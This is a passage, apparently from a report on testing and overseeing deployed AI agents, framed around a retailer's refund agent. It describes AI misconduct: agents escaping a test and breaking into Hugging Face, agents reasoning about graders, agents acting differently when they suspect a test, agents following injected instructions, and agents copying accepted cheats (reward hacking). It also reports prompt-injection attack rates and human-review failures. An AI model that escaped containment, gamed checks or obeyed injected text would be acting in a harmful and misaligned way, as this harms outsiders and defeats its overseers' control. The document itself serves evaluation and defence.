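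The weakest point is the evidence. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and they say that the scores in Kyvvu's product indicate seriousness and have not yet been tested as probabilities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such actions would be violations. They call for trials in real deployments and for records in which people have marked the actual violations. Koch and Wellbrock also collected no new data, but they offer testable predictions, such as that companies keeping the full set of evidence will spend less on resolving disputes. They also cite a benchmark in which checks before each step cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, which is encouraging but doesn't come from a live business.

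A retailer can collect some of the missing evidence cheaply by running a new rule in flag-only mode at first, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend. In this mode, the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. After a month, the retailer could count how many of the flagged emails were legitimate. It would also have to read a sample of the unflagged emails to find out what the rule missed. For rules that guard against serious harm, the retailer should run the trial on copies of past conversations, since a live trial wouldn't prevent the harm.

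## How testing for deployment differs from research evaluation

A research evaluation examines a model, while a deployment test checks whether one particular system does its job acceptably with the tools, limits and staff it will have in use. For example, when the retailer tries out a new rule on copies of past conversations, it is testing its own refund desk. The model's developer will usually have tested the model already, perhaps more thoroughly, but for a different purpose.

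| | Research evaluation | Deployment test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do, and how does it tend to behave? | Does this agent do this job well enough, and stay within its limits? |
| Object tested | A model, often with a few general-purpose tools | The whole system, including permissions, policy documents and the staff who approve actions |
| Safeguards | Often off, to show the model's full ability | On, because customers will meet the agent with them on |
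| Data | Usually invented | Realistic copies at first, then real records |
| Who can be hurt | Nobody if containment works, outsiders if it fails | Customers, staff and connected businesses |
| How long the duty lasts | The test ends once the developer has a result, though other duties may continue | As long as the agent is in use |
| Who must be told of failure | The developer's own safety staff, and sometimes a regulator | Often the affected customers and one or more regulators |

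AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that much of the current work on AI testing concerns the model rather than the finished application. Connecting a model to an organisation's data and processes adds points of failure. A model might apply every returns policy correctly in the laboratory and still refuse a refund on a £60 coat because the retailer's document store supplies an outdated 30-day policy. The system can also be safer than the model alone. If ordinary software takes the refund amount from the order, the model's occasional arithmetic errors hardly matter.

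IMDA therefore advises deployers to test whole workflows. It suggests checking whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and handles errors. For the coat, the retailer could compare the payment record with the agent's reply. It could also request £400 for a sofa to see whether the agent stops, and make the payment system time out to see whether the agent pays twice.

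Laboratories often switch safeguards off during testing because a model's refusal to do a dangerous task shows little about whether it could. The retailer has less reason to do this, but it can disable one check in a closed copy of its system to see whether another catches the problem. For example, if the refund tool lets a £400 request through, the payment system should still reject it.

Invented data is often too tidy. Made-up customer records may not include two people with the same name, or an order with no delivery date. Copies of real records do include such cases, but they are still personal data, so the retailer has to protect them as carefully during the test as in normal use. IMDA also asks deployers to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world. A sensible compromise is to connect the agent to a copy of the payment system that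 behaves like the real one but moves no money.

### Why an average score is not enough

Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of its test cases correctly. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all $k$ runs succeed is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

If an agent gets each refund right 95% of the time, it will get ten refunds all right about 60% of the time. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get a hundred all right about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of handling a hundred refunds without a mistake, it would need to get each one right about 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic applies within a single refund. If a refund has six steps and each works 99% of the time, all six work about 94% of the time.

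The formula also shows that an error-free test can be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has a 37% chance of passing 100 test cases without an error, and about a 5% chance of passing 300. So the retailer needs roughly 300 test cases without an error to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. It needs many more when testing for leaked records, because a 1% leak rate would be far too high.

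Repetition helps attackers too. If hidden text in an email steers the agent in only 1% of attempts, someone who sends a hundred such emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In practice, runs are often not independent. Suppose two agents both score 95%. Agent A makes random errors, so a customer it wrongly refuses a refund may well get one if she asks again. Agent B wrongly refuses a refund for every coat returned between day 31 and day 45, however often the customer asks. Agent B is probably easier to repair, but it wrongs every customer in that group until somebody notices the pattern. Running each case several times can reveal this difference between the agents, and IMDA recommends doing so, with small variations where needed.

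An average also treats all failures alike, so wrongly refusing a customer £60 counts the same as sending someone's address to a violent ex-partner. The retailer would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of failure. It might accept a few wrong refusals per thousand if customers can easily reach a person, but delay the launch if the tests produce even one leak.

### Testing who can see what at City Developments

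City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the business. Employees are allowed to see different data, and the company identified leaks between them as a key risk. It had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether the agent would reveal data to employees who weren't allowed to see it.

Knovel paired seven user accounts with four areas of the business, which gave 28 combinations to check. Testers logged in with a restricted account and gradually steered the conversation towards data the user was not allowed to see. For example, an employee with access only to property data might end up asking about a particular hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answer with what an authorised account received.

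That comparison matters because a language model can invent a plausible revenue figure. Without the authorised answer, a tester might not be able to tell an invented figure from a leaked one. Knovel also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions and tool calls to see whether it would fill in the missing parts.

The test covered the agent, the accounts and the permissions together, so a score for the model alone could not replace it. IMDA's case study describes the method but gives no leak rate, so it is more useful as a guide to running such a test than as evidence of how well agents keep data separate. The retailer could use the same method by logging in as one customer and asking increasingly indirect questions about another customer with the same name.

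### Singapore's trials with Google

Google and three Singapore government agencies tested computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser much as a person does. The trials covered three possible public-sector uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance trial, the testers gave the agent personal details that had nothing to do with the application, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in a significant number of cases. The recorded reasoning suggested that the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. Testers who checked only the finished form would have found the fault but not these possible causes.

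An agent's stated reasoning can be misleading, so a deployer should treat it as a guess to test. If the retailer's agent seems to be adding irrelevant details because it takes an instruction to mean it must use everything it is given, the retailer can change only that instruction and rerun the same cases.

The chatbot trial used real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system kept for testing. The agent read their replies from screenshots and had trouble reproducing long ones accurately. The testers also tried a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites or better prompts. The list is the stronger remedy because software can enforce it.

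### GovTech's phased rollout

Some problems appear only when people use an agent for their daily work. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026, after testing them for common failures and attacks. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

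During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring and tested a way for developers to connect agents to approved tools. It also had testers attack the new controls. In May 2026 it was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. It planned to release the outside connections gradually as well, starting with the design tool Figma.

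The first phase revealed configuration problems in the network and showed that constant permission requests were a burden on the people approving them. GovTech responded by letting users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can carry out some commands without asking. A laboratory test of the coding model would probably have missed the approval burden, because the problem was how much attention employees had to give the system.

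GovTech has not shown that the phased rollout prevented any particular harm, and its users were trained developers, who are easier to warn and retrain than shoppers. The retailer could start with returns from its own staff, then add small refunds for a few hundred customers, and raise the limit only after checking the results. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, was more cautious with its first public-facing agent and has employees read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. This would be slow on a busy refund desk but could work for the first week.

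IMDA also wants testing to continue after release. The retailer can keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun them every week and before any change to the policy, tools or model.

### When a laboratory test reaches outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary cause was that the agents were trying to find solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI found in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

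This finding shows how much a test's result depends on what surrounds the model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product, greatly reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards with hindsight. The retailer also can't conclude from these tests that its refund agent has the same protection, since a product built on an OpenAI model doesn't automatically include everything in Codex.

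Hugging Face had not agreed to any test, but it noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the test. IAPP reports that Hugging Face alerted the authorities before anyone had traced the intrusion to OpenAI. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security specialist Joshua Saxe says that companies have run this kind of test for years, but the models have changed. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test seemed poorly contained and monitored. Both can be right, because containment that was adequate for a weaker model may fail with a stronger one. Anthropic and Google have since each reported that their models also reached three real organisations during security tests.

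### Whether the AI Act covers laboratory tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the duty to do so "without undue delay". A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

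In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

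The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

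However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI never planned to test anything on Hugging Face, so the incident does not clearly fit this definition. But it would be odd if a company that carefully arranged a real-world trial had more duties than one whose agents ended up in somebody else's systems by accident.

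The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models run from the start of their main training until their retirement. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape from a test in May, which suggests that the Act covers at least some testing. Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

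Other lawyers focus on whether a company has put a model to use internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, also argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. On this reading, the Act would apply more readily to a model that a laboratory's engineers use every day than to one still being tested.

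Even if the Commission wins the argument, its power to restrict or recall models on the EU market may do little about a model that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problems.

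According to Heaton, the UK's ICO has contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. A developer there has less to gain by arguing that its model was unreleased, because data protection law covers the handling of personal data whether or not a product is on sale.

The AI Act's exemption will not help the retailer, because a pilot with real customers is real-world testing, and consumer and data protection law apply to it anyway. The dispute matters to the retailer mainly because it affects what the retailer can learn about the models it buys. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. A report to the AI Office might still never reach a retailer choosing between two models, so the retailer should also ask the vendor to commit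 in the contract to disclosing serious test failures.

### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves similarly in both. This is harder to assume when the model can detect that it may be in a test, because it may then act more carefully than it would with a real customer.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model's beliefs about a test can make its behaviour worse rather than more careful. OpenAI found that the agents often reasoned about how the test would be graded. Some had read the published paper and code behind it, and most believed that the right answer alone would not be enough. In many cases they kept trying to break into Hugging Face days after finding the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make the extra check they expected, so these attempts didn't improve their scores.

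A little algebra shows how suspicion of a test can make its result misleading. Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $a$ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and $b$ its rate in the others. The test measures

$$r = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

while the deployer mostly wants to know $b$, assuming the model rarely suspects a test when it serves real customers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $s$ is 95% and $r$ is 3%. In a hundred runs, the model would suspect a test in 95 and misbehave in three. If all three bad runs were among the five without suspicion, $b$ would be 60%. If none were, $b$ could be zero. The overall rate alone is consistent with anything in between.

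A model may suspect that it is being tested and still act the same way, in which case $a$ and $b$ are equal and the test result is sound. Researchers can compare runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may not voice every suspicion, and the scenarios that make it suspicious may differ from the rest in other ways.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. Soares reports that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. On the refund desk, an agent that mistook a strange but genuine complaint for a test might act as if the customer's money were not real.

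The retailer can reduce the problem by replaying real past conversations instead of writing artificial dilemmas, and by giving the agent the same instructions and tools it has in live use. It can then compare the results with a sample of live decisions. Checks outside the model are less affected by the problem. If the payment system rejects any refund above £100 without approval, it does so whether or not the model detects signs of a test. Testing that limit is therefore a far better guide to real use than testing whether the model keeps to the limit without that check.

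### What research evaluation still offers a deployer

Research evaluations help a retailer decide which models are worth testing on its own system. A large difference between two models' scores on the same test helps with this choice, but less so if one model more often identifies its input as a possible test.

Tests with safeguards off also show what an agent might do if the deployer's own controls failed, which the retailer can't safely find out with real customers. If a model is good at breaking into software, the retailer has a stronger reason to deny its refund agent any tool for running code, even though the agent's job has nothing to do with security.

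Laboratories can also run enough cases to find conditions that make bad behaviour more likely. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer.

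A refund agent can also face impossible tasks, such as when a customer demands money for an order that doesn't exist. OpenAI's finding suggests an easy test for the retailer, although it doesn't show that a refund agent would break its limits in this situation. The retailer can include requests that the agent has no permitted way to satisfy, limit how long it may keep trying, and check that it hands the customer to a person.

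Before relying on a vendor's test results, the retailer should ask which version of the model the vendor tested, and with which tools and safeguards enabled. If any of these differ from the product on sale, the retailer needs to rerun the relevant tests on its own refund desk.

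## Experiments on security, rule-following and human approval

### Prompt injection

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In July 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported attack success rates near 100% against a wide range of models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Participants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, to try to make it take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent's reply also gave the user no sign of what had happened. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against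 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools for tasks such as shopping and finance, the group closest to a refund agent, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Somebody emailing the retailer would have to guess both. But a real attacker could build up an attack over several messages, which the competition didn't allow. The concealment rule also lowers the rates, although a leaked address is a breach whether or not the agent's reply mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its headline rate.

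Newer models have replaced both of these. Gray Swan, which runs the competition, has since put 1,804 of the attacks that worked on several models into a fixed benchmark. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, and 0.0% in the tool-use scenarios. The rate for the best model from another company was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general filters on and the other models may or may not have had their own safeguards.

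Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan therefore also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and ran it on those same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows Fable 5.1's results on that test and two others, with and without safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection.

| Setting | Attempts that worked, safeguards off | Attempts that worked, safeguards on | Scenarios broken at least once, off | Scenarios broken at least once, on |
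|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Using a web browser | 2.6% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the browser test reused attacks developed against an older Claude model and allowed only ten attempts per scenario. In the coding test, the safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Slowing a persistent attacker helps, because each failed attempt gives the retailer a chance to notice, provided somebody reads the alerts. The share of successful attempts is a reasonable guide to the danger from an occasional malicious email, but the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds is a better guide if fraudsters are targeting the refund desk.

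All the successful attacks behind the high coding rate went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate filter against cybersecurity misuse had redirected about 64% of requests to that model. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter therefore seems to have increased exposure to a different risk, although the requests it redirected may have differed in difficulty from the rest. The retailer should ask its vendor whether the product ever switches models and, if so, test the fallback model too.

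*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that an automated attacker eventually succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and in 90 to 99 against each of six other models. Google's extra defences were off during the tests, and the attacker targeted only harmless actions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models are improving, but none of these results would justify letting the £100 refund limit depend on the model's judgement.

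### What defences cost in usefulness

A defence that makes the agent worse at its job may not be worth having. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measured both how well spotlighting protects an agent and how it affects the agent's work. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions.

| Model | Attacks that worked, undefended | With spotlighting | Tasks completed when not under attack, undefended | With spotlighting |
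|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 98.9% | 100% |

Spotlighting did not reduce the number of tasks these models completed, but it gave them very little protection. A retailer might as well use it, provided nobody treats it as a reason to loosen the agent's permissions. All four models are now noticeably less capable than the best, so newer ones may respond differently.

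Attacks also reduce how many ordinary tasks agents complete. Without spotlighting, DeepSeek V3.1 completed only 79.5% of its tasks under attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, shows a similar drop for GPT-4o-mini, from 77.5% to 62.6%. On the refund desk, hidden text in a forwarded email could leave a customer without her £60 even if the outsider gained nothing, and a log that records only successful attacks would miss her case.

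On average, attacks compromised 19.6% of the runs in *INFUSE*, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 but 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A small model may sometimes resist only because it can't carry out the hidden instructions, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean it is more secure. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the injection tests when the retailer upgrades its model, even if the new one is better at everything else.

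### Rule-following and confidentiality

Researchers usually study rule-following in a simulated company. They write a policy, invent a database of customers and orders, and have one language model play the customer and another play the agent. In *τ²-Bench*, the agent is told to be helpful and always follow the policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse a forbidden request and others to make a correct change. The agent passes only if both the final database and what it told the customer are right. The telecom tasks are harder to coordinate because the customer has to carry out some of the steps.

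The newer CRM-Agent-Bench breaks each score into components, including whether the agent took a forbidden action, changed a record it should have left alone, or disclosed information before checking the customer's identity. It reports speed and cost separately. A retailer can therefore set its own limit for each kind of failure instead of relying on the overall score.

The 132 customer-service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) are closer to disputes at a refund desk. Each has a written policy and a correct outcome worked out by hand.

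| What the agent has to do | Cases |
|---|---|
| Approve or refuse according to a rule | 71 |
| Pass the case to someone more senior | 34 |
| Handle a customer who misremembers a fact that the record contradicts | 12 |
| Check the customer's identity before acting | 10 |
| Respond differently depending on whether the customer keeps pushing | 5 |

A customer who insists her coat arrived 28 days ago, when the record shows 38, would belong in the third row. The simulated customers differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal, and the agent can send up to 24 messages in a conversation. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent gives in to pressure, but ten identity cases are far too few to establish that it is safe with personal data. An agent that wrongly skipped the identity check a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

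CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that Salesforce researchers published in 2025, tests how agents handle confidential information. The agents of that time showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it. Adding such instructions helped, but often made the agents worse at legitimate tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but the trade-off probably remains, because a model that has to judge what is confidential can tell people too much or too little. The retailer can avoid some of this trade-off by having software withhold a customer's record until she has passed the identity check.

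### How far simulated customers resemble real ones

Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, a fault that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". This is sometimes deliberate, as in *T1-Bench* (2026), which keeps its simulated customers from making requests that the agent's tools can't resolve. Real customers often make such requests, for example by asking about an order from another shop or for a refund in cash. An agent tested only on requests it can resolve will therefore perform better in the test than with real customers.

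Two studies compared the simulated customers with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people on 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, and kept the agent and scoring the same. The people behaved differently from the simulations. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used the same benchmark and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

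The scoring can be wrong as well. *Lost in Simulation* reports that τ-bench checks what the agent told the customer by searching its replies for specific strings. On its own, a search for "60" would pass a reply that promised £160 and fail one that promised sixty pounds. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* notes that later audits found problems in the tasks and scoring of that version.

Other features of these tests make agents look worse than they would be in use. A benchmark full of pushy or confused customers exaggerates how often the agent will meet one. Most simulated companies also lack the retailer's own controls, so a £400 refund that the payment system would have rejected counts as a full failure. These errors don't cancel out predictably, and nobody can convert a score of 80% into a number of wronged customers. But the kind of mistake does carry over to real use, so if an agent gives way to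 persistent simulated customers, the retailer has good reason to look for the same weakness in its own transcripts.

### Agents that copy one another

The tests so far mostly examine one agent at a time, but a retailer may run dozens of copies that share notes on past cases. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one of them cheats. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and predictions were fixed in advance, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. (An agent here is one session that submitted work, and some sessions count once per round.)

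Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Its instructions were to avoid writing code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

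Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed only its label, to test how much the acceptance mattered. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and let through only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read a reviewed cheat went on to cheat themselves. Agents seem to get both a working method and a sign that it is allowed from the record, and rejecting the cheat removes only the sign that it is allowed.

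A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the position of the planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the comparisons between labels. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

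The results depend heavily on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result is a poor basis for a retailer's choice of vendor, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem that was impossible to pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread under these conditions, but we can infer little from it about how often cheating starts in a working business.

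These conditions can still arise on a refund desk. Suppose the software pays a refund only if the record shows the date the parcel reached the warehouse, and the courier never scanned the parcel. An honest agent would report the problem, but another might invent a date, which the software would accept. If that case then goes into notes that the other agents read, they could do the same, and the retailer could have hundreds of invented dates by the end of the week.

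Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes checks the agents can't see. Here that could mean comparing the date with the courier's own data. Starting each case in a fresh conversation should also help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record also seems wise, although Vaid leaves it to future research whether this stops the spread.

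### People who check an agent's work

Human approval is the usual safeguard when neither the model nor the software is reliable enough. How much it helps depends on how many bad proposals people catch, and experiments on automation bias give only a rough estimate of this.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants first made an identification themselves, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Members of the US general public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. These rates are fairly low, perhaps because everyone had already committed to an answer. An employee on the refund desk, by contrast, starts from the agent's proposal and may never form a separate view. The experiment also covers only cases where people follow bad advice, not cases where they miss something the system failed to mention. Cadets differ from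 the public in many ways besides their training, so the gap doesn't show that a training course would halve the retailer's errors.

Explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies of explainable AI with evidence of automation bias and four without. The difference seems to depend mostly on who took part. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their normal work. Refund staff know their job, so they may be less prone to the bias. But if the retailer judges them by how many approvals they clear in an hour, they have the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

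The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens add this extra work by requiring a form to refuse but only one click to accept. The retailer could ask for a short reason in both cases. The report also mentions helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy, and notes that early experiences strongly shape later behaviour. New approvers might therefore start with a batch of cases that includes many of the agent's real mistakes.

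*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who noticed which errors when a person and a team of agents ran X-ray experiments together. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors in the three experiments. Other agents caught many of the errors, so these figures don't show how many went unnoticed. Agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A refund desk could divide the work similarly, with software checking dates and amounts and the employee checking whether the customer's story makes sense.

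Even a careful reviewer sometimes rejects a proposal that was right. If a share $e$ of the agent's proposals are wrong, and the employee catches a share $c$ of those but mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of the good ones, the share of wrong outcomes after review is

$$e(1 - c) + (1 - e)f$$

Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong, and the employee rejects 1% of the good ones and catches 26% of the bad ones. About 2.5% of outcomes are then wrong, compared with 2% if nobody had checked. She has to catch about half of the bad proposals before the review reduces the total number of mistakes. The review may still be worthwhile if she catches fewer, because a customer can challenge a wrong refusal, but the retailer may never recover a fraudulent £400. These numbers are invented, and the retailer needs to know its own before it can claim that approval makes customers safer.

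None of these studies reproduces the retailer's approval queue, where one bad refund may follow two hundred good ones. The retailer can measure what share of bad refunds its staff stop by planting some in the queue. It could plant 50 over a month, on test accounts so that no money moves. If staff stop 40, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. By planting more, the retailer could compare the rate at the start and end of a shift, or with and without the agent's explanation. The planted errors should look like the agent's real ones, and they should be rare, because people who come across a mistake every ten minutes will check more carefully than usual.

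## Field studies and surveys of agents in use

Interviews with people who build agents, providers' usage records and surveys of organisations provide the evidence on how many organisations have a reviewer and how much their agents do without one. Experiments can show that reviewers miss mistakes, but they don't measure either quantity.

### How developers build working agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The main results cover only the 86 survey respondents who described a system in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some results depend on far fewer answers. The last column below gives the range that would be consistent with each figure if the answers came from a random sample.

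| Finding | Answers behind it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 from the survey | 56–79% |
| 70% use an off-the-shelf model with written prompts and no further training | 20 interviews | 48–85% |
| 74% rely on people to evaluate the agent's work | 31 from the survey | 57–86% |

Pan and colleagues used a non-random sample, starting with their own professional contacts at large technology companies and widening the search from there. They recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the sample leaves out companies that don't let their engineers talk to researchers. They describe the result as a picture of the leading edge of practice. Several authors work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, both of which helped fund the research, along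 with Google, Amazon and others.

Two of the findings are also weaker than they sound. According to the abstract, 74% of the agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 39% combined human checks with a second language model that grades the output. The human checks also include checks that developers make before release, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approves what the agent does in use. The paper's chart labels the interruption within ten steps "user intervention", and 40% of the agents mainly serve outside customers, so the person who intervenes may be a customer. The refund agent, which stops after about three steps for the woman with the coat to say yes, might well count among the 68%, even though no employee has looked at her case.

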